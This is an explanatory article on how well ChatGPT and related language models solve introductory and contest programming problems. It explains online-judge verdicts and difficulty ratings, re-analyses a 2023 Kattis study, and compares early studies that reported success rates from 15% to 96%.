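# Can ChatGPT Solve Introductory Programming Problems, and Where Does It Fail on Harder Ones?

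## What a programming problem asks and how an answer is judged

In teaching and programming contests, a programming problem is a short text that describes some input and the output a program must produce from it. A student or contestant writes the program, and a marker, now usually an automatic one, runs it to check the output. Since November 2022, anyone has also been able to paste the text into ChatGPT, OpenAI's system for answering typed requests, and get a finished program in seconds. Early measurements of how often these programs work varied widely. *Kattis vs. ChatGPT* (Dunder, Lundborg and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT solved 19 of 127 problems, while other researchers of the same period found success rates above 90%. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing what the problems demanded and how the researchers marked the answers.

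ChatGPT, like Claude and Gemini, is a chat model, or chatbot, which is a general language model that people use by typing requests in a conversation. *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* (Denny, Prather and colleagues, 2023) describes language models as neural networks that learn from vast quantities of text and can then produce prose, poetry or source code. When a user pastes in a problem, the model uses all the text so far to compute how likely each possible next piece is (a word, part of a word, a bracket), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It produces code and the explanation around it in the same way. Because the pick usually involves some chance, the same request can produce different programs. Denny and colleagues gave Codex, an older code-writing model from OpenAI, seven wordings of one exercise 50 times each, and the solutions varied a good deal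 even for the same wording.

Nothing in this procedure runs the program. A chat model may add below its code that the output for the example is 11, but that 11 is more predicted text, and no computer has executed anything. This changes only if the model has tools, meaning that it can hand the code to a computer and read what comes back. Reports on newer models therefore often state the condition: the contest results in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on a language model of that name, are for the model without a Python tool. (Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and agents, which can run code and revise it in steps, both came after the 2023 experiment.)

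### What courses and contests ask for

Researchers in computing education call a first university programming course CS1 and the course that follows it CS2. The content of CS1 is fairly similar across courses. *SDF CS Core*, part of the curriculum guidelines from ACM, a professional society for computer scientists, includes variables (named values), conditions (do this only if that holds), loops (repeat this), and functions (named, reusable pieces of program). It also includes classes, lists and dictionaries where the language supports them. Classes bundle data with the functions that work on it, and dictionaries are tables in which a program looks up values by key. The topics in UVM's syllabus (2023), for a Python course at the University of Vermont, begin with types, variables, functions, branching and loops.

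The programs are short. Dunder and colleagues estimate that many of the Kattis tasks in the 2023 experiment need between 3 and 20 lines, and about 10 on average. In most of them, the program must get the input into a usable form and then perform one operation on it. The exam questions that Denny and colleagues used ranged from adding up simulated dice rolls to listing, in order, the keys that share the largest value in a dictionary.

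An invented problem of this kind: given a list of whole numbers, print the sum of the positive ones. For the list 4, −2, 7 the right output is 11. In Python, once the program has read the list, the whole answer is

```
total = 0
for x in numbers:
    if x > 0:
        total = total + x
print(total)
```

The problem statement already gives the method, so a student who understands loops and conditions only has to write it as code.

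Programming gets harder in later courses. ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) lists algorithms, programming languages and software engineering alongside the fundamentals as knowledge a working programmer needs. Software engineering involves programs with many parts that several people must understand and keep running. Contests mostly leave that out and test the choice of algorithm, the method by which a program gets from input to output. *Arup's Problem Rating System*, a scale from 1 to 9 for a summer camp in contest programming, shows how the difficulty rises. At level 1, the solver does what the statement says. By level 3, the solver may need an observation of their own, together with a sort or a built-in data structure. Levels 4 to 6 test what a university course in data structures or algorithms teaches, with more awkward details at each level. From level 7 on, problems can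 require techniques outside the standard undergraduate courses, or hide the underlying task behind a story. Arup remarks that ordinary undergraduates could solve many level 7 problems if a slow program were good enough.

### How an online judge tests a program

An online judge runs a submitted program on hidden inputs and reports whether it passes. Examples are LeetCode, Codeforces and Kattis, which a large European university brought into its programming courses in 2002. Each test case consists of an input and the output that a correct program must give. According to Kattis' *Problem Package Format*, a problem has secret test cases and usually also sample ones, which appear in the problem statement.

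Kattis' *How judging works* describes the procedure. The judge first compiles the program, which means translating it into a form the machine can run; for a language such as Python, it checks the syntax instead. It then runs the program afresh on each test case, always in the same order, and stops at the first error. The result is a verdict, and different programs for summing positive numbers can receive all five of the common verdicts.

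A program with the colon missing after `for x in numbers` gets the verdict *compile error*. If the total starts at the first number in the list instead of at zero, the program gets a *run-time error* when a test contains an empty list, because there is no first number and the program crashes. A loop that never ends gives *time limit exceeded*. If the condition is mistakenly written as `x > 1`, the program still prints 11 for the sample, and it gets *wrong answer* only if a hidden list contains a 1. The program above is *accepted* if it reads its input correctly. Kattis also has a few rarer verdicts, such as one for programs that use too much memory.

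Empty lists are a standard test of beginners' programs. When Denny and colleagues gave Codex an exercise that asks for the average of some values, it did badly on tests of this kind, which contained no valid values to average.

A program must print its answer in the required format as well as compute it correctly. Kattis compares the program's output with the expected output piece by piece, and by default it ignores extra spaces but not extra words. Kattis warns users that printing a line such as "Please input the first number:" is enough for a rejection. This matters for chat models because a program that would satisfy a person at a keyboard can fail on a judge if it prints such prompts.

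A verdict may not reflect everything wrong with a program. On Kattis, it records only the first failure. Kattis' *List of possible judgements* points out that a program with the verdict wrong answer may also be too slow, and that the judge never inspects the output of a program that ran out of time. Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, instead ran every test and recorded the worst verdict by a fixed order of priority, so a crash on one test outranked a wrong answer on another. Verdict counts from studies using these two rules are therefore not strictly comparable.

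The number and quality of the hidden tests matter even more. Kattis uses a wide range of tests, typically much larger than the samples, and its problem setters try to include inputs that break bad solutions. Jha and Jha ran each program on at most three public test cases. A program with the slip `x > 1` could easily pass three small tests, so "accepted" in their study is weaker evidence that a program is correct than "accepted" on Kattis.

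### All or nothing

On most Kattis problems, a program must pass every test case. University contests work the same way. Under the *Judging Notes* for a 2025 contest in Japan, judges accept a submission only if it is correct on all input, and a team receives a 20-minute penalty for a rejected one. The contest was part of the ICPC, the main international programming contest for universities.

Some of the rejected programs in the 2023 experiment passed some of the tests. One passed 12 of 21 on a problem of middling difficulty and counted as unsolved. If the judge stopped at the first error, as is usual on Kattis, the program passed twelve tests in a row, failed the thirteenth, and was never run on the remaining eight, so 57% may not be the share of tests it could pass. A program that passed only one test may have passed only the sample.

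Course marking is often more lenient. Exams usually give each question a weight and add up the points, and a human marker can give credit for a sound idea with a bug in it. Some judges also support scoring problems, in which an accepted program earns a number of points. When Denny and colleagues put Codex through two CS1 exams, they used the same test cases, question weights and penalties for wrong submissions that had applied to the students. They also corrected trivial formatting errors in the model's output, such as a missing comma, reasonably assuming that a student would have done so. On Kattis, the missing comma could have caused the whole answer to be rejected. The same answers can therefore earn a respectable mark or appear to fail, depending on the marking scheme.

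Scores also depend on how many tries a model gets. First-attempt success, which research papers write as pass@1, is the share of problems that a model solves with a single answer. Jha and Jha measured this. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* allowed up to eight submissions for each contest problem and accounted for the penalties that a human contestant would have incurred. A model can write a different program on each attempt, so any comparison of a score from eight tries with a score from one should note the difference.

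### When a correct program is too slow

Contest problems differ most clearly from beginners' exercises in their time limits. In a second invented problem, a program is given 200,000 numbers and a limit T, and must count the pairs of numbers whose sum is at most T within one second. For the numbers 8, 1, 5, 3 and T = 8, the answer is 3, because only 1 + 3, 1 + 5 and 3 + 5 stay within the limit.

The statement again suggests a method, which is to look at every pair:

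```
count = 0
for i in range(n):
    for j in range(i + 1, n):
        if numbers[i] + numbers[j] <= T:
            count = count + 1
print(count)
```

This program is correct. It makes six checks for four numbers and n(n − 1)/2 for n numbers, which is about 20 billion when n = 200,000. A modern computer performs hundreds of millions of simple operations a second, according to *Time complexity*, a chapter of Antti Laaksonen's handbook for contest programmers. At half a billion a second, the program would need 40 seconds. The chapter also reports that a different program with the same double loop took 5.3 seconds on 100,000 numbers. Twice as many numbers make about four times as many pairs, so 200,000 would take about 21 seconds. Either way, the verdict is "time limit exceeded". The program would take even longer in Python, which usually runs such loops far more slowly than the languages most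 contestants prefer.

A workable solution relies on an observation that the problem statement does not contain. The program sorts the numbers from smallest to largest and puts one pointer (a marker for a position in the list) at each end. If the two numbers at the pointers add up to at most T, the left number can also pair with every number in between, since none of those is larger than the right number. The program counts all these pairs at once and moves the left pointer inward. If the sum is above T, the right number is too big to pair even with the smallest remaining number, so the program moves the right pointer inward.

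```
numbers.sort()
left, right, count = 0, n - 1, 0
while left < right:
    if numbers[left] + numbers[right] <= T:
        count = count + (right - left)
        left = left + 1
    else:
        right = right - 1
print(count)
```

On the sorted list 1, 3, 5, 8 with T = 8, the program first finds 1 + 8 = 9 and drops the 8. Then 1 + 5 = 6 fits, so 1 pairs with both 3 and 5, and 3 + 5 = 8 gives the third pair. Every step removes one number, so a list of 200,000 numbers takes fewer than 200,000 steps. Sorting takes more, roughly n times the base-2 logarithm of n comparisons, or about 3.5 million here. The total is under four million steps, compared with 20 billion for the first program, and easily fits into a second. USACO Guide's *Two Pointers*, a lesson on a training site for young contestants, teaches the same technique on the related task of finding two numbers with a given sum.

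Both programs are about equally long and give the right answer on any sample small enough to print in a problem statement, so only the large hidden tests can distinguish them.

### What a difficulty rating means

A count of solved problems doesn't show how hard they were, a complaint that *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) makes about much testing of models. Twenty exercises like the sum of positive numbers count the same as twenty problems that stump good contestants. Difficulty ratings help separate the two. LeetCode, where many people practise for job interviews, labels problems Easy, Medium or Hard. Kattis rates them from 1 to 10, and Dunder and colleagues report that easy ends at 2.7 and hard begins at 5.4. Codeforces, a contest site, uses ratings from about 800 to 3500.

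The numbers come from how people fared. On Codeforces each contestant has a rating, which rises and falls with their results, and problems have ratings on the same scale. If the two are equal, the contestant has about an even chance of solving the problem during a contest; *CodeElo* (2025), a test of language models on Codeforces problems, specifies that this means a problem the contestant has not seen before. Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of the site, puts the chance at 0.75 for a problem 200 points below one's own rating and at 0.9 for one 400 points below. Those figures fit the usual formula of the Elo system, a method for rating players in chess and other games:

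P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)),

where r is the contestant's rating and d the problem's. A contestant with a rating of 1200 has, by this formula, one chance in about a thousand on a problem of 2400. The formula also works backwards. From the problems that a model solves and fails, a researcher can estimate the rating of a human contestant with the same record, and that is what people mean when they give a model a Codeforces rating.

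Kattis uses a variant of the same system, so its ratings depend on more than success rates. "Contact Tracing" and "Crusaders of the Lost Mark" both have a success rate of 11%, but the first is rated 5.1 and the second 8.5, presumably because stronger programmers had tried the second.

Such ratings depend partly on who happened to attempt each problem. Kattis problems with very few submissions tend to be rated medium because there is little data, so a medium rating sometimes means the difficulty is unknown. On Codeforces, Mirzayanov found that the harder problems in rounds for weaker contestants had been rated too high, mainly because strong participants had skipped them and the calculation had counted this as failure.

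What counts as easy or hard also depends on the audience. Jha and Jha call Codeforces problems rated up to 1400 easy and those rated above 1900 hard. The pair-counting problem would probably be rated 1200 or 1300 there, which would make it easy by their standard, but many students finishing a first course would submit the double loop.

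## The 2023 Kattis test: 19 problems solved out of 127

In spring 2023, Dunder and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT could do the work of a student in an introductory programming course. They had it write programs for 127 Kattis problems of widely varying difficulty and submitted the programs to Kattis for judging. The course they had in mind was compulsory for several engineering degrees at a large technical university in Europe. It had more than 100 students, and its teachers had used Kattis for several years.

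### Where Kattis problems come from

Teachers use Kattis to check programs so that they can spend lab sessions helping students. Contest organisers use it to judge submissions, and the ICPC notes for the 2023 North America Championship refer teams to Kattis' documentation for the details of judging. Coaches also use the public site. *Arup's Kattis Problem List* sorts the site's problems by topic for students training for contests.

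Dunder and colleagues say that Kattis generates its problems automatically, and their research question is about "automatically generated coding tasks". This seems to be a misunderstanding. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) built a test for language models partly out of Kattis problems, and they list Kattis among the sites where programmers share problems, so people write these problems. Someone who writes a problem for a contest has no reason to stay within the content of a first course.

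Kattis gives difficulty ratings to one decimal place, but the ratings of rarely tried problems can be off by a whole point or more. "Counting Trees" was rated 6.9 after 172 submissions and 5.7 after three more, two of them successful. "Crusaders of the Lost Mark", which had about 1,300 submissions, moved only from 8.6 to 8.5 after another six.

### How the researchers ran the test

Dunder and colleagues chose the problems at random but aimed for an even spread across difficulty. They rounded each rating down to a whole level, so level 1 covers ratings from 1.0 to 1.9. Their study counts levels 1 and 2 as easy, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 and above as hard. Kattis uses slightly different cutoffs, so a problem rated 2.8 is medium on the site but easy in the study.

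The researchers copied each problem text directly from Kattis into ChatGPT-3.5, the free version at the time, and asked for a solution in Python. They submitted the program to Kattis and recorded the verdict. They gave ChatGPT one try per problem and did not show it the verdict. They left out problems with many formulas or figures, which are common among the harder ones, because these were hard to transfer to ChatGPT.

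### What the judge accepted

Kattis accepted 19 of the 127 programs, or 15%. Ten of them solved problems at level 1, seven at level 2 and two at level 4. The easiest of these problems had a rating of 1.3, and ChatGPT solved it in 11 lines, consisting mainly of conditions. The hardest had a rating of 4.2, and ChatGPT's solution took 55 lines, with loops, functions, lists and matrices, so the problem was probably not a simple one rated medium for lack of data.

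Alongside the counts for each level, Dunder and colleagues give percentages: 8% for level 1, 6% for level 2 and 2% for level 4. These are shares of all 127 problems, but they are easy to misread as success rates for each level, which would suggest that ChatGPT failed almost all of even the simplest exercises. The text does not state how many problems each level contained, but it does list the ratings of 19 rejected programs that passed some of the tests. Each is a known failure at a known level, which limits how high the success rate at that level could be.

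| Level | Accepted | Rejected after passing some tests | Success rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 47% |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| 7 and above | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The true rates at levels 1, 2 and 4 must be lower, because another 89 programs passed no tests, and some of those were surely for problems at these levels. The ratings had an average of 4.3 and a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of 2. Ratings spread evenly from about 1 to just under 8 would have nearly the same average and deviation. If the ratings were spread roughly that way, each level had 18 or 19 problems, and ChatGPT solved a little over half of those at level 1, not quite 40% at level 2 and about one in ten at level 4.

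The overall success rate of 15% depends heavily on the mix of problems. With the same model and judge, the rate would have been nearly half, on this estimate, for a sample from levels 1 and 2 alone, and zero for a sample from level 5 upwards.

Dunder and colleagues summarise the decline as a correlation of −0.48 between a problem's rating and ChatGPT's success, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value here means that successes get rarer as ratings rise. When one of the two quantities is a yes or a no, the correlation can be written as

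r = (A − B)/s × √(p(1 − p)),

where A is the average rating of the solved problems, B the average rating of the unsolved ones, s the standard deviation of all the ratings and p the share of problems solved. With s = 2 and p = 0.15, a correlation of −0.48 means that the solved problems were 2.7 points easier on average. Since the average over all problems was 4.3, the solved ones averaged about 2.0 and the unsolved ones about 4.7.

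With 19 problems solved and evenly spread ratings, the strongest possible correlation was about −0.6, which ChatGPT would have reached by solving exactly the 19 easiest problems. The actual value of −0.48 is fairly close to that, so problems were hard for ChatGPT in a fairly similar order as for people.

The study also reports that, on the average problem in the sample, Kattis had accepted 37% of all human submissions, and 82% of the people who tried had eventually succeeded. If people stop once their program is accepted, these figures imply a little over two submissions per person. ChatGPT had one, so it is fairer to compare its 15% with the 37%. Even that comparison somewhat favours the humans, because they choose which problems to attempt and can use earlier verdicts to improve later submissions.

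### How the other 108 programs failed

Of the 108 rejected programs, 83 (77%) received the verdict wrong answer, 16 (15%) run-time error and 9 (8%) time limit exceeded. None received a compile error, so all 127 programs were valid Python. Dunder and colleagues write that crashes were the most frequent issue, but this is presumably a slip, since they report about five times as many wrong answers as run-time errors.

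The 19 programs that passed some tests and the 89 that passed none deserve separate attention.

Kattis runs the samples from the problem page first, so a program that passed no test failed on an example whose correct output was in the problem text. Kattis' help page *My submissions are getting rejected what can I do* says this usually points to a fundamental fault, such as printing extra text or failing to read the input in the specified way. For example, if a line of input holds two numbers and a Python program tries to read it as one, the program crashes immediately. Subtracting the partly successful programs from the totals shows that, of the 89 programs that passed no test, 70 gave wrong answers, 15 crashed and 4 exceeded the time limit. Samples are normally small, so the four slow programs probably contained endless loops, although Kattis' *How judging is done* explains that the judge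 cannot distinguish an endless loop from a program that is slightly too slow.

Only 38 of the 127 programs passed the first test, and 19 of those passed all the others. Dunder and colleagues recorded verdicts but did not analyse the causes, so we don't know how many of the 89 that failed the first test had the right method and only handled input or output badly. Some may have solved a different problem from the one in the text. In either case, a student who ran the program once on the sample would have noticed the error. ChatGPT could not run its programs, and the researchers did not run them on its behalf because they wanted to measure what it could do alone.

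For the 19 partly successful programs, Dunder and colleagues list results such as "1/13", which they convert to 8% and describe as the share of inputs accepted. But Kattis stops judging at the first error, so a program with 1/13 failed the second test and never ran on the other eleven. Ranking a program with 3 out of 5 (60%) far above one with 12 out of 40 (30%) would therefore be a mistake, because the second program passed four times as many tests.

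Eight of the 19 passed one test and three passed two, so these eleven may have passed only the sample tests. The other eight passed between 3 and 12 tests, so they must have been partly right, at least for small or simple inputs. Thirteen of the 19 gave a wrong answer, five exceeded the time limit and one crashed.

Slowness caused a larger share of the failures among programs that passed the first test (5 of 19) than among those that failed it (4 of 89). The overall share of 8% probably understates the problem, since a program that gives a wrong answer on an early test may also be too slow.

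The 19 acceptances are more reliable than the partial scores. The problems listed with partial results had between 2 and 78 tests, with a median of 18. Wrong programs can pass when there are few tests. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand 12 programs that had passed problems with only two test cases and found that 8 were wrong.

### What could have changed the score

Treating the 127 problems as a simple random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 22% for ChatGPT's success rate. ChatGPT's answers also vary from one request to the next, so a single answer per problem isn't enough to tell which failures were bad luck.

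OpenAI updated ChatGPT-3.5 on March 23, during the month of testing. Dunder and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing on a single day. They do not report the results before and after the update separately, so its effect is unknown. The update would be most troublesome if they had worked through the problems in order of difficulty, because its effect on the results would then look like an effect of difficulty.

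Leaving out problems with many formulas and figures probably spared ChatGPT some failures. The effect on the main pattern should be small, since most of the omitted problems were hard and ChatGPT solved no problems at level 5 or above. Hendrycks and colleagues also removed problems that relied on figures, but they wrote software to preserve the formulas in the others and converted formulas that were images to text.

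Using Python may have lowered ChatGPT's score slightly. In a test of 19 models on 83 contest problems, *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) found systematically lower pass rates in Python than in C++, which usually runs much faster. But even if all nine programs that exceeded the time limit had passed in a faster language, ChatGPT would have solved only 28 of the 127 problems, or 22%.

### Could ChatGPT have passed the course?

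Dunder and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT does well only on easy problems, and that students can therefore make only limited use of it to pass introductory courses. The claim about easy problems follows from the data, but the claim about courses assumes that problems drawn from the whole of Kattis resemble introductory coursework, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

As evidence for a resemblance, the researchers note that many of the problems need only a few lines of basic Python. But a short program can still be hard to find, as the pair-counting problem in the previous section shows. Judging by the problems' ratings, the test seems to go well beyond a first course. When Hendrycks and colleagues sorted Kattis problems for their own test, they called those rated below 3 introductory, those from 3 to 5 interview-level (as in job interviews for programmers) and those above 5 competition-level.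 Even their introductory class is fairly generous, since it includes problems that most programmers with one or two years of experience can solve without complicated algorithms, such as counting the vowels in a text.

The average difficulty in the 2023 sample was 4.3, which is interview-level by this division. ChatGPT solved 17 introductory problems, two interview-level problems and no competition problems. A first course that set mainly introductory problems would have been a much easier test, but by the estimate above, ChatGPT would still have failed more than half of them on the first try.

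Whether that is enough to pass depends on the course's assignments, exam and pass mark, none of which Dunder and colleagues tested. The 127 problems did not come from the course's own assignments. They also assumed, as they point out, that students would paste in the problem text and use the answer unchanged. A student who gave ChatGPT the crash message, or who deleted an extra line of output, might have fixed some of the 89 programs that failed the first test, but the experiment does not measure how many.

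So the study gives no good grounds for believing that ChatGPT would have failed a first course in 2023. It does show that Kattis would usually have rejected ChatGPT's first answer if a student had submitted it unchecked, and almost always at level 3 or above. This is enough to support the researchers' advice that teachers should not ban ChatGPT but should have students evaluate its answers critically.

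Other researchers got far higher scores from the same generation of models. *Evaluating ChatGPT-3.5 Efficiency in Solving Coding Problems of Different Complexity Levels* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5-turbo solved 92% of easy problems, 79% of medium ones and 51% of hard ones in another collection. The gap is so large that the 15% score on Kattis probably doesn't depend on the model alone.

### Before and after 2023

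ChatGPT did rather well compared with earlier models. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-Neo, the best model they tested on introductory problems, passed every test on 3.9% of them. It solved less than 1% of interview-level problems and none of the competition problems. They had trained GPT-Neo on thousands of similar problems, whereas Dunder and colleagues used ChatGPT as it was available to students.

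Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 127 problems with a newer model. *Evaluating ChatGPT-3's efficacy in solving coding tasks* (2025), published in *Language Testing in Asia*, is the closest study. It reports that ChatGPT solved 16 of 124 Kattis tasks (13%) and did better on the simpler ones. That agrees with the 2023 result, but the study also used an old model. The article oddly describes these programming problems as English language assessments, so relying on it as independent confirmation would be unwise.

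On LeetCode, the leading models now do almost as well on hard problems as on easy ones. *PerfArena* (2026) tested current models on 33 problems at each of LeetCode's three difficulty levels, in seven programming languages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 100% of its programs accepted on easy and medium problems and 99% on hard ones. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini still fell from 99% on easy problems to 73% on hard ones. LeetCode's difficulty labels cannot be converted into Kattis ratings, so we cannot use these figures to work out how many of the 127 problems either model would solve.

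## Why studies of 2022 and 2023 reported success rates from 15% to 96%

Scores from 2022 and 2023, when researchers first gave course exercises to language models on any scale, range from 15% on Kattis to 96%. The models tested are now all several generations old, but people still cite the scores, sometimes misstating what they measured. For example, Guertault (2025), in *Investigating the capabilities and limitations of ChatGPT to perform programming assignments*, gives 56.1% and 68% as one model's results on programming tasks, when both come from multiple-choice tests.

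The oldest study is the Codex experiment that James Finnie-Ansley and others published in 2022 and Denny and colleagues later summarised. Codex answered all the questions in two Python exams from a CS1 course and would have ranked 17th among the 71 students who took both. In *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?*, Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5-generation text-completion model, on 599 exercises from three Python courses. Later that year, in *Thrilled by Your Progress!*, they ran GPT-4 on the same material.

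*Large Language Models in Introductory Programming Education* (Kiesler and Schiffner, 2023) used all 72 Python tasks from CodingBat, a free practice site for beginners. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to solve programming exercises* (Piccolo, Denny and colleagues, 2023) used 184 Python exercises from an introductory course in bioinformatics, which teaches biologists to process data by computer. *ChatGPT, can you generate solutions for my coding exercises?* (Ouh, Gan and colleagues, 2023) used 80 exercises from a Java course. *Can ChatGPT Pass An Introductory Level Functional Language Programming Course?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treated ChatGPT as a student in a second-year course on OCaml, a language in which programs consist mostly of functions that work on values and on other functions.

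| Study | Model | Tasks | Marking and attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denny and colleagues | Codex | Two CS1 exams in Python | Points, minus penalties for wrong submissions; trivial formatting errors corrected; several attempts | 78.5% and 78.0% of the points |
| Savelka and colleagues | text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 530 multiple-choice questions and 69 coding activities in Python | Points; one attempt at each question, repeated attempts at coding with the grader's feedback | 64% of the questions; failed all three courses |
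| Savelka and colleagues | GPT-4 | The same 599 exercises | The same | 84% of the questions; 72% of the coding points at first, 83% after feedback |
| Kiesler and Schiffner | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4 | 72 CodingBat tasks in Python | All tests; one attempt | 95.8% (GPT-3.5), 94.4% (GPT-4) |
| Piccolo and colleagues | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 184 bioinformatics exercises in Python | All visible tests, exact output; up to ten attempts with feedback | 75.5% at first, 97.3% in the end |
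| Geng and colleagues | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 31 homework problems in OCaml | Points; average of five answers, no hints | 16 problems (52%) fully right |
| Ouh and colleagues | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4 | 80 exercises in Java | Comparison with correct solutions | Generally accurate; invalid solutions where tasks relied on figures or class files |
| Dunder and colleagues | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 127 Kattis problems in Python | All tests; one attempt | 15% |

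### The same model at both ends of the range

Kiesler and Schiffner reported the highest success rate, 96%, and Dunder and colleagues the lowest, 15%, although their methods were similar. Both studies used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 in the first half of 2023. In both, the researchers pasted in the task text, took the first answer, and counted a Python program as correct only if it passed every test, so partial marks and retries cannot explain the 81-point gap. OpenAI may have updated ChatGPT between the two experiments, but an update within one generation is unlikely to account for much of the gap. Nearly all of it must come from differences between the tasks.

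CodingBat's tasks are very small, and a computing educator from Stanford wrote them for novices. Most are clearly worded and come with sample inputs and outputs. They ask for a function instead of a whole program. In this format, the exercise of adding up the positive numbers in a list would ask for a function that receives the list and returns the total. A program on Kattis would also have to read a line of text, split it into numbers and print the result. These extra steps may explain some of the 89 Kattis programs that failed the first test.

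Difficulty accounts for another part. By the estimate in the previous section, ChatGPT would have scored about 55% if all 127 Kattis problems had been at the lowest level, which would close about half of the gap to CodingBat. The other half must come from the format, the wording, earlier exposure to the solutions, or the easiest Kattis problems still being harder than CodingBat's.

GPT-4's scores from the same year also vary with the tasks. It solved 94% of the CodingBat tasks. According to OpenAI's report, which Savelka and colleagues cite, the model solved 31 of 41 easy LeetCode problems (76%) and 21 of 80 medium ones (26%).

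Success rates differed much less between one teacher's exercises and another's. *ChatGPT in the classroom* (2024) describes a test on 72 exercises from a functional programming course in Scala, where most of the solutions were at most six lines long. That test and the one by Piccolo and colleagues, on bioinformatics exercises, both used the January 30, 2023 release of ChatGPT. Guertault reports that the first answer was right for 68% of the Scala exercises, compared with 75.5% of the bioinformatics exercises. With only 72 Scala exercises, this difference could be due to chance. For ordinary coursework in early 2023, a first-try success rate of about 70% to 75% may be more typical than either 15% or 96%.

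Wording affects success rates even when the task stays the same. Two of GPT-3.5's three failures on CodingBat came from ambiguous descriptions, and so did two of GPT-4's four. In an experiment cited by Savelka and colleagues, Copilot, a programming assistant that then ran on a version of Codex, solved 47.9% of 166 public exercises from their original text and 79.0% after the researchers reworded the instructions.

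Researchers also adapted or left out tasks before testing, in different ways. Dunder and colleagues dropped problems with many formulas or figures, the kind of material ChatGPT failed on in the Java study. Piccolo's group kept exercises with long data files and cut the files to a few lines when they did not fit into ChatGPT's input. ChatGPT solved all 24 exercises shortened this way. Savelka's group split 32 project tasks into 69 smaller activities for a similar reason. A student would have had to think of these workarounds, so the scores partly reflect the researchers' skill in presenting a task.

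### Full marks and partial marks

*Thrilled by Your Progress!* gives results for each project task, so the same programs can be scored by points earned or by tasks with full marks. On its first submissions, GPT-3.5 earned 53.6% of the available points but got full marks on only 11 of the 32 tasks, or 34%. GPT-4 earned 71.7% of the points and full marks on 18 tasks, or 56%. Both full-mark counts treat as failures two tasks that the researchers did not attempt because they required tools outside the model. An all-or-nothing rule would have lowered the scores by 19 and 15 percentage points for the same code. Part of that difference arises because some easy tasks carried many points. For example, one task on simple scripts was worth 50 of the 760 points, and both models earned all 50.

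The OCaml homework gives a similar result. ChatGPT fully solved 16 of 31 problems, or 52%, but its average score across all the problems was 68% because several other solutions passed most of their tests.

Small mistakes also have worse consequences in OCaml than in Python. Before an OCaml program runs, the compiler checks that every value has the type the code expects, for instance that a function for whole numbers never receives text. If the check fails, the program does not run, and the course's automatic grader could give no credit for the parts that were right. ChatGPT scored zero on nine problems, seven of them because of compile errors, which were mostly type mismatches. A Python program with the same mistake might have run and passed some of its tests.

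ChatGPT also lost marks for reasons other than strict marking. In the last two assignments, students build MiniCaml, a small programming language, including the parts that check types and run programs. ChatGPT got zero on five of the six problems in these assignments, and hints did not help. Geng and colleagues contrast this with its good results on topics that students find hard, such as functions that take other functions as input. Those problems had short solutions, whereas the MiniCaml problems required reasoning about types throughout.

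The studies also had different rules for output formatting. Piccolo and colleagues required an exact match. On 17 exercises, ChatGPT's program had the right logic but printed something like "Number of worms in the last box: 5" where the grader expected just "5". Ignoring such differences could have raised the score on the first attempt from 75.5% to as much as 85%. Denny's group made small formatting corrections, which helped Codex reach 78%.

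The abstract of the OCaml study reports that ChatGPT earned a B− and ranked 155th among 314 students, but the grade and the rank probably come from different rounds of the experiment. ChatGPT ranked 155th in the second round, when the researchers gave it hints, as a teaching assistant might during office hours. Without hints it ranked 220th. The B−, which the paper gives as 67%, seems to belong to the round without hints. The course weighted homework at 30%, the midterm at 20% and the final exam at 50%, and with those weights ChatGPT's marks come to about 67% without hints and about 80% with them.

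### First answers and later ones

According to Savelka and colleagues' summary of the 2022 experiment, Codex solved 43.5% of 23 exam questions on its first attempt and 72% after further attempts. Its exam mark of 78% includes credit for the later successes, minus penalties for the earlier failures. The same experiment can therefore support claims that Codex failed most exam questions on its first attempt and that it beat three quarters of the class.

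In the study by Piccolo's group, ChatGPT's success rate rose from 75.5% to 97.3% when it was allowed more attempts. Between attempts, a person reported the error message, pointed out that the output was wrong, or repeated the request. The person played a naive programmer, never supplied code, and suggested a small code change only seven times. The 97.3% still describes ChatGPT together with someone who checks its programs. Kiesler and Schiffner could have reported 100% if they had also counted later attempts, since ChatGPT corrected all of its CodingBat failures after follow-up requests. On one task, GPT-3.5 had to be shown the failed tests three times before it produced a correct answer.

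Geng and colleagues asked each question five times and averaged the scores, which makes the result depend less on luck without raising the expected score. Most of the other scores come from one answer per task.

### Newer models

The Python courses compare model versions most clearly, because three generations of OpenAI models answered the same multiple-choice questions. A GPT-3 model got 37.5% right, GPT-3.5 got 64.3%, and GPT-4 got 84.1%. Two of the courses consisted only of such questions and required at least 70% on every test. GPT-4 passed both courses, while GPT-3.5 passed neither. On the third course's coding activities, GPT-4 scored 18 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the first submission. After feedback from the grader, GPT-4 had 83.4% of the points, which Savelka and colleagues judge would almost certainly have been enough to pass.

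Even in this comparison, more than the model changed. GPT-4 accepted inputs at least twice as long, so more of a task's instructions and starting code could fit, and the researchers worded its prompts differently. These differences probably matter less than the model itself, because the gain was slightly larger on short multiple-choice questions, where room for longer inputs cannot have helped much.

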